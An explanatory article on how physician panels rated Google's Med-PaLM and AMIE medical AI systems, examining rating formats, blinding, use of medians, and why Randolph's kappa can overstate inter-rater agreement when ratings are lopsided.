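# Physician panel ratings of Med-PaLM and AMIE, and how far the physicians agree

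## What are Med-PaLM and AMIE, and how do physicians rate them?

Med-PaLM and AMIE are medical AI systems that Google has built and tested since 2022. Both run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Med-PaLM writes answers to medical questions. AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, holds a typed conversation with a patient, then proposes diagnoses and treatment.

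Consultations and long written answers to questions such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" can't be marked against an answer key, as a multiple-choice exam can. Google therefore recruited physicians to score the systems' responses on many separate criteria, called axes, such as likelihood of harm and showing empathy. In several of these studies, the physicians scored the system above human physicians who had done the same task. The reliability of that result depends on who the raters were, how many rated each case, and whether they agreed.

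### The systems

The first Med-PaLM appeared as a preprint in late 2022 and in *Nature* in July 2023, according to Google Research's project page, *Med-PaLM*. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, started from Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Without changing those parameters, they used a small set of examples to train a short string of extra numbers that goes before each question to steer the model towards medical answers. Med-PaLM answered 140 health questions of the kind the public types into a search engine. One group of clinicians answered the same questions, and a different panel of nine clinicians rated both sets of answers. The panel found 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of the clinicians' answers. The model did worse on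 other measures, and the researchers concluded that it remained inferior to clinicians.

Google introduced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, and the journal article, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025. Med-PaLM 2 is a newer base model, PaLM 2, trained further on collections of medical questions. The study again compared the model's answers with answers by physicians, who had no time limit, could look things up, and were told to write for a layperson of average reading comprehension. A small pilot used 20 harder, real questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford Medicine. It compared answers from the model, which could search the web, with one set of answers by generalists and another by specialists in the field of the question.

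AMIE began as a system for diagnosis, also built on PaLM 2. It trained partly on simulated consultations in which it played the doctor, the patient and a critic who told the doctor what to improve. The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), covered 149 patient scenarios. The journal version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), covered 159. The ten added scenarios are probably the ten in the journal version that describe patients with no new worrying diagnosis. AMIE was compared with 20 primary care physicians (PCPs), half in India and half in Canada, who typed into the same chat window as AMIE.

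The next version of AMIE was meant to help manage care after diagnosis, when symptoms change between appointments, guidelines are updated and medication needs adjusting (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*). *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared this version with 21 PCPs over 100 scenarios of three visits each. It runs on Google's Gemini models. The component that talks with the patient is based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to the preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025). A second, slower component reads clinical guidelines and drafts the management plan, which covers tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up. The PCPs could consult the same 627 guideline documents. Another version of AMIE can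 also interpret images and clinical documents. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), 18 specialists in dermatology, cardiology and internal medicine rated both this version and PCPs.

### Three ways to collect a rating

In the simplest format, a physician reads one answer and rates it on one axis at a time. The Med-PaLM 2 study used twelve axes per answer. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a cold, and the answer recommends it without mentioning stomach ulcers. On the axis for the extent of possible harm, the options range from no harm through mild and moderate harm to life-threatening injury and death, and the physician might choose mild harm. For their main results, Singhal and colleagues counted how often a rating fell into the best category, so these results don't distinguish mild harm from death.

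This format is also poor at distinguishing between good answers. Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians scored about the same on the 140 questions, and the sample was too small to detect differences of the size that did appear. The researchers therefore moved to pairwise ranking on a larger set of 1,066 questions. The physician sees two answers to the same question and picks one, or declares a tie, on each of nine axes. For example, answers A and B might give the same range of weeks for a sprained ankle to heal, but only B adds that a person who cannot put weight on the foot should have an X-ray. The physician would pick A when asked "Which answer omits more important information?", and that would count in favour of B. Pairwise ranking picks up small differences, but a count of wins doesn't show how large they were or whether either answer was good enough to give to a patient.

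Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with an online, text-based version of the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to examine their students. In an OSCE, the candidate consults with an actor who plays a patient from a script, and an examiner marks the performance on a fixed form. In the study, each patient actor went through a scenario twice, once with a primary care physician (PCP) and once with AMIE, for at most 20 minutes each time. Afterwards, the PCP and AMIE each filled in a questionnaire with a management plan and a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The actor rated the consultation from the patient's side. Specialists in the relevant field then read and rated the transcript and the questionnaire.

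Suppose the script describes a 58-year-old man whose chest tightens when he climbs stairs. A cardiologist gives the first transcript 3 out of 5 for history-taking because nobody asked about heart disease in the family. The second transcript includes that question, and she gives it a 4. Like an OSCE examiner, she has the correct diagnosis in front of her, along with notes on the ideal tests and treatment. This should bring specialists' ratings closer together than unaided judgement would, at least on the clinical axes, though it can help less on axes such as empathy.

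Liévin and colleagues converted pairs of five-point ratings on management reasoning into preferences by counting the consultation with the higher score as the winner and equal scores as a tie. About half of the comparisons were ties. A "preference" for AMIE in that study therefore means that its consultation received a higher score, not that a specialist chose it after seeing both consultations side by side, as in the pairwise ranking of Med-PaLM 2. For the overall quality of the management plan, the same researchers counted a 4 or 5 as favourable and did not distinguish between lower scores.

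### Blinding, order and the median

The raters in all of these studies were blinded, meaning they did not know whether a physician or a model had produced what they were reading. In the first AMIE study the patient actors did not know either, and both AMIE and the PCPs were instructed never to reveal whether they were human. Without blinding, a physician's distrust or admiration of AI could affect the scores. Even with it, raters may guess the source from length, layout and tone.

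The other precaution is to randomize the order. Tu and colleagues let chance decide which consultation came first. A specialist who has just read an excellent consultation may be harder on the next one, and an actor knows a script better the second time. If AMIE always came second, such effects would look like differences in quality. With random ordering, they should roughly cancel out over many scenarios. The Med-PaLM 2 researchers also shuffled the order in which the two answers appeared.

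Physicians differ in their judgments, and any one of them may rate poorly on a given day, so in the AMIE studies three specialists rated each case independently. For ratings on a scale, the researchers reported the median, or middle, score. To decide whether a diagnosis on the list matched the correct one, Tu and colleagues took a majority vote.

If three specialists rate a management plan 5, 5 and 1, the median is 5, so the results don't distinguish it from a plan that all three rated 5. The mean would be 3.7, which would at least suggest a problem. The third specialist may have misread the scale, in which case the median is useful because it limits the effect of such errors. But she may have been the only one to notice that the proposed drug is dangerous in combination with another that the patient already takes. If all 100 plans in a study had these same ratings, the published figure would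 be 100% favourable, although a third of the individual ratings were the worst possible.

The median can also widen a gap between two groups. If each of three specialists independently gives a favourable rating with probability *p*, at least two do so, making the median favourable, with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Suppose that 80% of individual ratings are favourable for the model and 60% for the physicians. About 90% and 65% of the medians are then favourable, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 25. Real ratings are not independent, because specialists tend to agree on cases that are plainly good or bad, so the actual effect is probably smaller. Calculating its size requires the individual ratings, or another statistic computed from them, rather than the medians alone.

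In the first Med-PaLM study, a single clinician rated each answer, so the ratings can't show whether other clinicians would have disagreed. For Med-PaLM 2, three physicians rated each of the 140 answers, and the researchers pooled all the ratings without first taking a median, so one dissenter in three lowers the score. The pairwise ranking on 1,066 questions seems to have used only one physician per pair, since the number of paired ratings equals the number of questions.

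### Where the axes come from

Google drew up its own list of questions for rating written answers. Singhal and colleagues based it on an earlier framework for judging language models in medicine, which they extended after focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the USA and India. The harm scale follows a reporting format of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Hospitals use that format for harm that has already happened to a patient, but someone rating a written answer has to imagine a reader who acts on it. Three clinicians then tried out the questions on sample answers, and the team revised the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. This is sensible practice, but it means the study could start only after some agreement had been reached. The researchers acknowledge in the Med-PaLM 2 article that the list is not a formally validated instrument.

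Tu and colleagues drew AMIE's axes from three established sources, after asking OSCE examiners in Canada and India which published criteria they considered standard. The sources are PACES, the practical examination of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians; the questionnaire that the UK General Medical Council has doctors use to collect patient feedback; and a published review of best practice in patient-centred communication. The researchers added questions on diagnosis and management. For the 2026 study they also added questions on management reasoning, which they adapted from research on how physicians plan care and describe as a pilot. Using criteria from examinations for human doctors makes the comparison with PCPs easier to defend. However, the criteria were written for doctors and patients who can see and hear each other, and PCPs do not normally take a history by live text chat.

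### The studies side by side

Newer models have overtaken every version that these physicians rated, and Google has replaced PaLM, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In January 2025, Singhal and colleagues cautioned that the field had changed considerably since Med-PaLM 2 came out. Work on AMIE has also continued, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions evaluations in oncology, cardiology and ophthalmology. The scores below are therefore not a guide to what current systems can do, although the rating methods have changed far less than the models.

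| Study | Year of journal article | Items rated | Raters per item | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM (Singhal and colleagues) | 2023 | Answers to 140 questions | 1 clinician | In line with scientific consensus: model 92.6%, clinicians 92.9% |
| Med-PaLM 2, single answers (Singhal and colleagues) | 2025 | Answers to 140 questions | 3 physicians | No significant difference from physicians' answers |
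| Med-PaLM 2, pairwise ranking (same article) | 2025 | 1,066 pairs of answers | Apparently 1 physician | Raters preferred the model on 8 of 9 axes |
| Med-PaLM 2, bedside pilot (same article) | 2025 | Answers to 20 questions | 11 generalists and 1 specialist | Both groups preferred specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time |
| AMIE for diagnosis (Tu and colleagues) | 2025 | Consultations in 159 scenarios | 3 specialists and 1 patient actor | AMIE ahead of PCPs on 30 of 32 specialist axes and 25 of 26 patient-actor axes |
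| AMIE for disease management (Liévin and colleagues) | 2026 | Consultations in 100 scenarios of three visits | 3 specialists and 1 patient actor | Plan appropriate overall at the first visit: AMIE 95%, PCPs 72% |

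## What does a high agreement score between physicians mean?

Three specialists rated every case in the AMIE studies, so the researchers could check how often the three agreed. Tu and colleagues summarized this agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ), which equals 1 when raters never differ. κ has several versions, and for the same ratings one can be 0.84 and another slightly below zero. The gap is widest when nearly all the ratings fall in the same category, as they usually do when the model performs well.

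### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same judgement. Suppose two cardiologists each compare the model with a PCP in 100 cases. They agree that the model did at least as well in 70 cases and worse in 10, and they disagree on the other 20, so raw agreement is 80%. With three raters, researchers average over the three possible pairs. A unanimous case counts as 1 and a two-to-one split counts as 1/3, because only one pair agrees.

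Raw agreement is hard to interpret on its own, because raters who pay no attention to the cases will still agree on some of them. Two people tossing coins agree about half the time. Early studies used the raw figure anyway, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues recount in *Beyond kappa* (1999), until Jacob Cohen proposed κ in 1960 to discount the agreement that chance would produce. The general formula is:

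κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance would give 50% agreement and the raters reach 80%, their agreement beyond chance is 30 of a possible 50 percentage points, so κ is 0.6. A κ of 0 means the raters agreed as often as chance predicts, and a negative κ means they agreed less often.

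All versions of κ start from the same observed agreement and differ only in how they calculate chance agreement, as Gwet explains in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Cohen calculated it from how often each rater gives each answer. If the two cardiologists' 20 disagreements divide evenly, ten in each direction, each of them said "at least as well" in 80 cases out of 100. Two raters judging independently at those rates would both say "at least as well" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both say "worse" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and Cohen's κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

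Fleiss' κ works for three or more raters. It pools everyone's ratings into one overall share, *p*, and puts chance agreement at *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The raters can change from case to case, so cardiologists can rate the heart cases and neurologists the headaches. Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can count a 5 against a 1 as a bigger disagreement than a 5 against a 4. For yes-or-no judgements it is usually very close to Fleiss' κ, and Gwet has proposed a way to calculate it with similar arithmetic.

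Randolph's κ assumes that chance would spread ratings evenly over the categories, regardless of how often the raters use each one. With *k* categories, chance agreement is therefore 1/*k*. With two categories it is 0.5, so κ is (raw agreement − 0.5) / 0.5, or 2 × raw agreement − 1. The cardiologists' raw agreement of 0.80 gives a Randolph's κ of 0.60, compared with a Cohen's κ of 0.38.

The same two-category formula has other names. It is the S index in *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement*, the G-index in Gwet's article, and the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in Shankar and Bangdiwala's 2014 comparison, *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

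For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for history-taking, researchers often report an intraclass correlation. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) gives the basic ratio behind it, which is the variance between the people measured divided by that variance plus the variance from measurement error. The article's example is weighing scales with an error of half a kilogram. That error hardly matters among adults, whose weights range from about 50 kg to more than 100 kg, so the ratio is close to 1. The ratio is lower among newborn babies, whose weights range only from about 1.5 to 5 kg.

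The same thing happens with physicians' ratings. Suppose a specialist's error has a variance of 0.25, or about half a point on the scale. If the consultations range from very bad to excellent and their true quality has a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. If nearly all of them are good and their true quality has a variance of only 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.1 / 0.35, or about 0.29, even though the specialists are rating just as carefully.

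### How 92% agreement can be the lowest possible

Two specialists judge 100 cases. Both say "model at least as good" in 92 of them. Only the first specialist says "worse" in four cases, and only the second does in the other four, so they never agree that the model is worse. Raw agreement is 92%, so Randolph's κ is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84, which is conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement.

Each specialist said "at least as good" in 96 cases, so chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.9232, slightly more than the 0.92 observed. Cohen's κ is therefore (0.92 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about −0.04. Fleiss' κ and Krippendorff's α also round to −0.04.

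The negative value comes from the eight split cases. Each specialist rated the model "worse" in four cases, and the other disagreed on all four. With only four "worse" ratings each, they could not have split on more than eight cases, so 92% is the lowest raw agreement they could have reached. *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives a similar example, in which two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and so must agree on at least 80%.

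How high would Randolph's κ be if the raters' judgements had nothing to do with each other? Suppose that each says "at least as good" with probability *p*, independently of the other and whatever the case. Both say it with probability *p*², and both say "worse" with probability (1 − *p*)². Then:

raw agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*² − 2*p* + 1

Randolph's κ = 2 × (2*p*² − 2*p* + 1) − 1 = 4*p*² − 4*p* + 1 = (2*p* − 1)²

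The expected score is 0 when *p* is 0.5, 0.36 when *p* is 0.80, 0.64 when it is 0.90, and 0.81 when it is 0.95. Two raters could ignore the transcripts and roll a twenty-sided die for each case, writing "worse" if it lands on 1 and "at least as good" otherwise. Their expected score would be 0.81, but their expected Cohen's κ would be 0. The result also holds for three raters, because it holds for every pair of them. If two raters write "at least as good" with different probabilities, *p* and *q*, the expected score is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

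Whenever about 95% of ratings favour the model, Randolph's κ will be around 0.8 or higher, even if the specialists don't agree at all on which cases belong in the other 5%. This doesn't imply that the specialists in the AMIE studies rated at random.

### The case for Randolph's κ

A low Cohen's κ can be just as misleading. Suppose the model really was at least as good as the physician in all 100 cases, and each specialist misjudged four of them because they were tired or misclicked. If they misjudged different cases, there would again be 92 cases where both say "at least as good" and eight where they disagree. Each specialist would have been right in 96% of cases, but Cohen's κ would still be −0.04.

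In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low κ as a paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala give an example similar to the one above, in which two raters both approve 90 cases, disagree on ten, and never both disapprove. Raw agreement is 90%, Cohen's κ is −0.05, and the two-category version of Randolph's κ is 0.80. Shankar and Bangdiwala also illustrate a second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti found, which is that raters with opposite tendencies can get a higher Cohen's κ than raters with similar ones, even when raw agreement is the same. With raw agreement at 60%, κ is 0.13 when both raters lean towards yes, and 0.26 when one leans towards yes and the other towards no.

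The problem is worst when nearly all cases fall in one category, but it can start much earlier. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* puts the threshold at about 60% of cases. Tu and colleagues cited this kind of imbalance as a reason for choosing Randolph's κ over Krippendorff's α, because on several axes specialists rarely judged AMIE worse than the PCP.

In 2005, Justus Randolph proposed his κ as an alternative to Fleiss'. He argued that Fleiss' version suits tasks in which raters must put a fixed number of cases into each category, as when examiners have to fail exactly ten candidates out of 100. Raters in most agreement studies have no such quota, and he argued that chance agreement should then depend only on the number of categories. The specialists who rated AMIE had no quota either, but their guesses wouldn't necessarily split evenly between the categories. Two specialists who hardly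 ever say "worse" will agree by chance far more than half the time.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that most ratings aren't guesses. Nobody can observe which ratings are guesses, so Gwet estimated their share from how evenly the ratings divide between the categories. The more lopsided the division, the less guessing he assumed. With two categories, the estimated chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of yes ratings. For the two specialists that is 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.077, which gives an AC1 of 0.91, even higher than Randolph's κ.

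Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated ratings in which 95% of the cases truly belonged in one category and each rater guessed 5% of the time. Cohen's κ fell 32% to 39% short of what he defined as the true reliability, the formula that Randolph uses fell 4% to 5% short, and AC1 less than 1%. This evidence is limited because the simulated raters were always correct unless they were guessing, and they guessed either category with equal probability. Vach and Gerke object that Gwet took his "true" value from the same framework that he used to derive AC1, so AC1 would be expected to come closest. They also point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. As a result, AC1 rises as the ratings become more lopsided, even if raw agreement stays the same. Two independent raters who each say yes 95% of the time would get an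 AC1 of about 0.90.

The dispute is about what a lopsided set of ratings means. The raters may be sure of themselves and the model good, but the raters may also be lenient, or the question too easy to pass. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by including some consultations with known serious errors and counting how many each specialist catches.

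The table below compares the worked example with two other sets of 100 cases. The last row gives the chance that, when one specialist says "worse", the other does too.

| | No shared "worse" cases | Two shared "worse" cases | Evenly divided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "at least as good" | 92 | 94 | 46 |
| Split, half each way | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Both say "worse" | 0 | 2 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 96% | 92% |
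| Randolph's κ | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's κ, Fleiss' κ, Krippendorff's α | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "worse" | 0% | 50% | 92% |

Randolph's κ is the same in the first and last columns, although the specialists agree on none of the bad cases in the first and nearly all of them in the last. Cohen's κ may also be unreliable, because a study with so few bad cases can't estimate it precisely. Each specialist says "worse" four times in both the first and middle columns, but Cohen's κ rises from −0.04 to 0.48 because in the middle column they agree on two of those cases.

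### The verbal labels

Researchers often translate κ into words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values below zero are "poor" agreement, 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Douglas Altman later adapted the scale and called the top band "very good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* recommends his wording because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true.

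The same ratings can get a different label under a different coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a Cohen's κ of 0.565, or "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial". Vach and Gerke argue that researchers shouldn't use the labels for AC1, because Landis and Koch meant them for κ values that correct for how often each rater uses each category. The same objection applies to Randolph's κ when ratings are lopsided. Raters whose ratings are statistically independent reach "substantial" once about 89% of their ratings fall in one category, and "almost perfect" at about 95%. Tu and colleagues used these labels for Randolph's κ in the AMIE study.

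### Which figures to read together

Anyone reading a published Randolph's κ needs at least the base rate beside it, meaning the share of all individual ratings that say "at least as good". With these two figures it is possible to work out Fleiss' κ for a yes-or-no judgement, whatever the number of raters:

Fleiss' κ = (Randolph's κ − (2*p* − 1)²) / (1 − (2*p* − 1)²)

Here *p* is the base rate, and (2*p* − 1)² is the Randolph's κ that independent raters would get. At a base rate of 80%, independent raters would score only 0.36. If the actual raters score 0.90, Fleiss' κ is 0.84, so they largely agree on the individual cases. With the same score of 0.90, Fleiss' κ falls to 0.47 at a base rate of 95% and to 0.14 at 97%.

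The base rate has to come from the individual ratings, because medians of three ratings are usually more lopsided. Putting the median figure into the formula gives too low a value for Fleiss' κ.

The raw agreement and each rater's base rate also help. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* recommends checking whether raters use the categories equally often before calculating any coefficient. If one specialist says "worse" in 2% of cases and another in 30%, they have different standards, and a single κ doesn't show this. The full table of counts is the most helpful, because anyone can use it to calculate any coefficient they prefer. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't follow the long-standing advice to publish several indices together.

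### Average verdicts, individual cases and other panels

People use agreement scores to judge whether the raters agree that the model is better on average, whether they agree on which cases it handles badly, and whether another panel would reach the same conclusions.

Each rater's base rate shows their average verdict. In the worked example, both specialists found the model at least as good as the physicians in 96% of cases, and their negative Cohen's κ does not count against that verdict. But "at least as good" includes ties, so readers need separate counts of wins, ties and losses. The model would be slightly worse than the physicians overall if all 96 cases were ties, and far better if they were all wins.

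De Vet and colleagues recommend calculating agreement separately for each category, which shows whether raters agree on the bad cases. Agreement on "worse" is twice the number of cases where both raters say "worse", divided by that doubled number plus the number of cases where they split. They illustrate the method with invented figures, modelled on a real study in which two rheumatologists looked for joint damage in pairs of X-rays from 46 patients. The rheumatologists agree on 83% of the patients, and Cohen's κ is 0.45. When one says the damage has progressed, there is an 89% chance that the other agrees, but when one says it hasn't, the chance is only 56%. In a study of a medical model, agreement on "worse" matters to anyone who wants to correct the model's mistakes or keep it away from certain patients. In the worked example, agreement is 0% on "worse" and 96% on "at least as good".

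All these coefficients describe the raters who took part, so it is harder to tell whether another panel would reach the same judgments. In his 2008 article Gwet also gave formulas for the margin of error, but he restricted them to uncertainty about the cases and left uncertainty about the choice of raters for later work. A narrow margin of error therefore doesn't rule out that other specialists would have judged differently. For example, three cardiologists who trained at the same hospital may agree on when chest pain calls for an urgent scan, while a cardiologist from another country may think all three too cautious. Tu and colleagues call for more replication, with a deliberately more diverse pool of clinicians and lay raters, to explore how ratings vary between observers. Adding more cases would make the estimate for the original raters more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds for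 other raters.

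## How well did physicians agree on Med-PaLM's written answers?

Google has published agreement scores for only one set of Med-PaLM ratings, in which physicians scored Med-PaLM 2's answers to 140 consumer questions. It has published none for the first Med-PaLM study or for the pairwise ranking in which physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers over physicians' answers on eight of nine axes.

### One clinician per answer

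Of the 140 questions in the first study, 100 were common web searches, 20 were questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 were about medicines. Nine clinicians working in the USA, the UK and India rated the answers, with one clinician rating each answer. Singhal and colleagues asked them whether each answer agreed with the scientific consensus, whether it opposed the consensus, or whether no consensus existed. The clinicians judged that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians and 61.9% of answers by Flan-PaLM, the model before its medical tuning.

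One answer in 140 is 0.7 percentage points, so the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is less than one answer. Gaps this small can easily change direction. Singhal and colleagues reported possible harm in 5.8% of Med-PaLM's answers and 6.5% of the clinicians' in the preprint, but 5.9% and 5.7% in the journal version.

One rating per answer is enough to detect large differences. The nine clinicians who rated the answers found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers (about 26) and 1.4% of the answers written by clinicians (about two). Differences in strictness between raters could hardly produce such a gap unless the strictest of the nine happened to rate most of the model's answers.

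When only one clinician rates an answer, though, we can't tell whether a poor rating reflects a bad answer or a strict rater. For example, a clinician in the USA may consider an answer that tells women to start having mammograms at 40 to be in line with consensus, while one in the UK, where routine screening starts later, may not.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a much larger and deliberately diverse group of raters. They note that experts' views of harm may vary with location, experience and culture, and that physicians often disagree about the severity of harm that has already happened in a hospital. Using nine clinicians made the results less dependent on any one of them, but the researchers didn't measure how much the nine differed. The three clinicians who tried out the questions beforehand all rated the same 25 answers from each collection, but the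 article gives no agreement score for them. The researchers also didn't test whether a clinician would give the same answer the same rating twice.

### Three physicians per answer

Singhal and colleagues recruited 15 physicians (six in the USA, four in the UK and five in India) to rate answers in the Med-PaLM 2 study. Three randomly chosen physicians independently rated each Med-PaLM 2 answer. Answers written by physicians or by the original Med-PaLM got only one rating each, so the agreement scores cover only Med-PaLM 2's answers. The scores can't show whether the raters agreed that the model was as good as a physician, because that would also require several ratings of each physician-written answer.

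Randolph's κ was above 0.8 on ten of the twelve axes, which the researchers call "very good" agreement. It was above 0.6, or "good", on the other two, which ask whether the answer leaves out important content and whether it contains content it shouldn't. The researchers gave only these ranges in the text and plotted the value for each axis in a chart. They chose Randolph's κ, as Tu and colleagues did, because very few ratings were unfavourable on some axes.

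Randolph's κ is higher when most ratings fall in one category, as they do here. The preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), lists the share of ratings in the best category for each axis, which makes it possible to check how much this raised κ. For evidence that the model had understood the question, 413 of the 420 ratings (98.3%) were in the best category.

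Agreement would be lowest if the seven unfavourable ratings fell on seven different answers. The physicians would then be unanimous on 133 answers and split two to one on seven. The minimum raw agreement is therefore (133 + 7/3) / 140, or 96.7%, and the minimum Randolph's κ is 0.93.

The same reasoning works for any base rate *p* above two-thirds. With three ratings per answer, the share of answers with a split is at most 3(1 − *p*), and each split lowers raw agreement on that answer by two-thirds. Raw agreement is therefore at least 1 − 2(1 − *p*), which gives:

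lowest possible Randolph's κ = 1 − 4(1 − *p*)

When more than 95% of ratings are favourable, κ must be above 0.8. The table shows the result of this formula for all twelve axes, along with the κ expected if raters' judgements were statistically independent.

| Axis | Med-PaLM 2, best category | Physicians, best category | Lowest possible κ | κ expected from independent raters | Reported κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
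| In line with consensus | 91.7% | 92.1% | 0.67 | 0.69 | Above 0.8 |
| No possible harm | 93.3% | 92.9% | 0.73 | 0.75 | Above 0.8 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 95.5% | 97.1% | 0.82 | 0.83 | Above 0.8 |
| Evidence of comprehension | 98.3% | 97.1% | 0.93 | 0.93 | Above 0.8 |
| Evidence of correct recall | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.89 | 0.89 | Above 0.8 |
| Evidence of reasoning | 97.4% | 97.1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Above 0.8 |
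| No incorrect comprehension | 98.6% | 97.1% | 0.94 | 0.94 | Above 0.8 |
| No incorrect recall | 93.3% | 95.0% | 0.73 | 0.75 | Above 0.8 |
| No incorrect reasoning | 96.2% | 96.4% | 0.85 | 0.85 | Above 0.8 |
| No inaccurate or irrelevant content | 90.0% | 97.1% | 0.60 | 0.64 | Above 0.6 |
| No important content missing | 88.1% | 87.1% | 0.52 | 0.58 | Above 0.6 |
| No sign of bias | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.89 | 0.89 | Above 0.8 |

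On seven of the ten axes with "very good" agreement, the number of favourable ratings guaranteed a score above 0.8. For inaccurate or irrelevant content, the lowest possible score was 0.60. The two axes with the lowest agreement also have the lowest base rates, so physicians may not have found them harder to agree on than the others.

The scores for consensus, extent of harm and incorrect recall are more informative because they are higher than we would expect from independent raters. If κ was calculated on two categories, best and not best, a Randolph's κ above 0.8 implies a Fleiss' κ of at least 0.35 for consensus and at least 0.20 for the other two. For missing content, Fleiss' κ could be between 0.05 and 0.52. The consensus and harm axes had more than two options, and if the researchers counted each option separately, the minimum Fleiss' κ values would be lower.

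The physicians clearly agreed that most of the answers were good. There is much less evidence that they agreed on which ones were bad, and on several axes they gave so few bad ratings that 140 answers were not enough to show whether they agreed.

### No significant difference on 140 questions

None of the twelve differences between Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians was statistically significant. The closest to significance was for inaccurate or irrelevant content, where physicians scored better (97.1%) than Med-PaLM 2 (90.0%; p = 0.076). For these tests, the researchers randomly selected one of the three ratings of each Med-PaLM 2 answer, because each physician's answer had only one rating.

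Singhal and colleagues call the comparison largely underpowered because of the small sample, but the model also had little room to outperform the physicians. If 92% of the physicians' answers matched the consensus, the model would have needed about 99%, by a rough calculation, for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that the two were equally good. The margin of error for the physicians' 92.1% runs from 87.9% to 96.4%.

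The researchers also wrote 240 adversarial questions, meant to provoke harmful or biased answers, and had four physicians rate each answer. The physicians found 76.9% of Med-PaLM 2's answers in line with consensus, compared with 58.5% of Med-PaLM's, and rated Med-PaLM 2 significantly higher on all twelve axes. This comparison included no answers by physicians.

The published agreement scores don't cover the adversarial answers either, although those answers would have been a better test of agreement. At a base rate of 76.9%, independent raters would be expected to reach a Randolph's κ of only 0.29, so a score above 0.8 would have been strong evidence that physicians agreed on individual answers.

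### One physician per pair

The researchers excluded eight of the 1,066 pairs from the pairwise ranking because of display problems. The table shows which answer raters judged better, so for harm, "model better" means the rater considered the physician's answer more harmful.

| Axis | Model better | Physician better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects medical consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
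| Recall of knowledge | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Reasoning | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Less inaccurate or irrelevant content | 14.1% | 26.6% | 59.4% |
| Omits less important information | 64.0% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Less demographic bias | 4.3% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Smaller extent of harm | 41.8% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
| Lower likelihood of harm | 44.5% | 6.7% | 48.8% |

Physicians' answers did better than the model's only on inaccurate or irrelevant content. They also did better on this axis in the single-answer ratings, and by a wide margin in the comparison with the first Med-PaLM. It is hard to tell how serious the problem was, because the question covered both false statements and true ones that the reader doesn't need.

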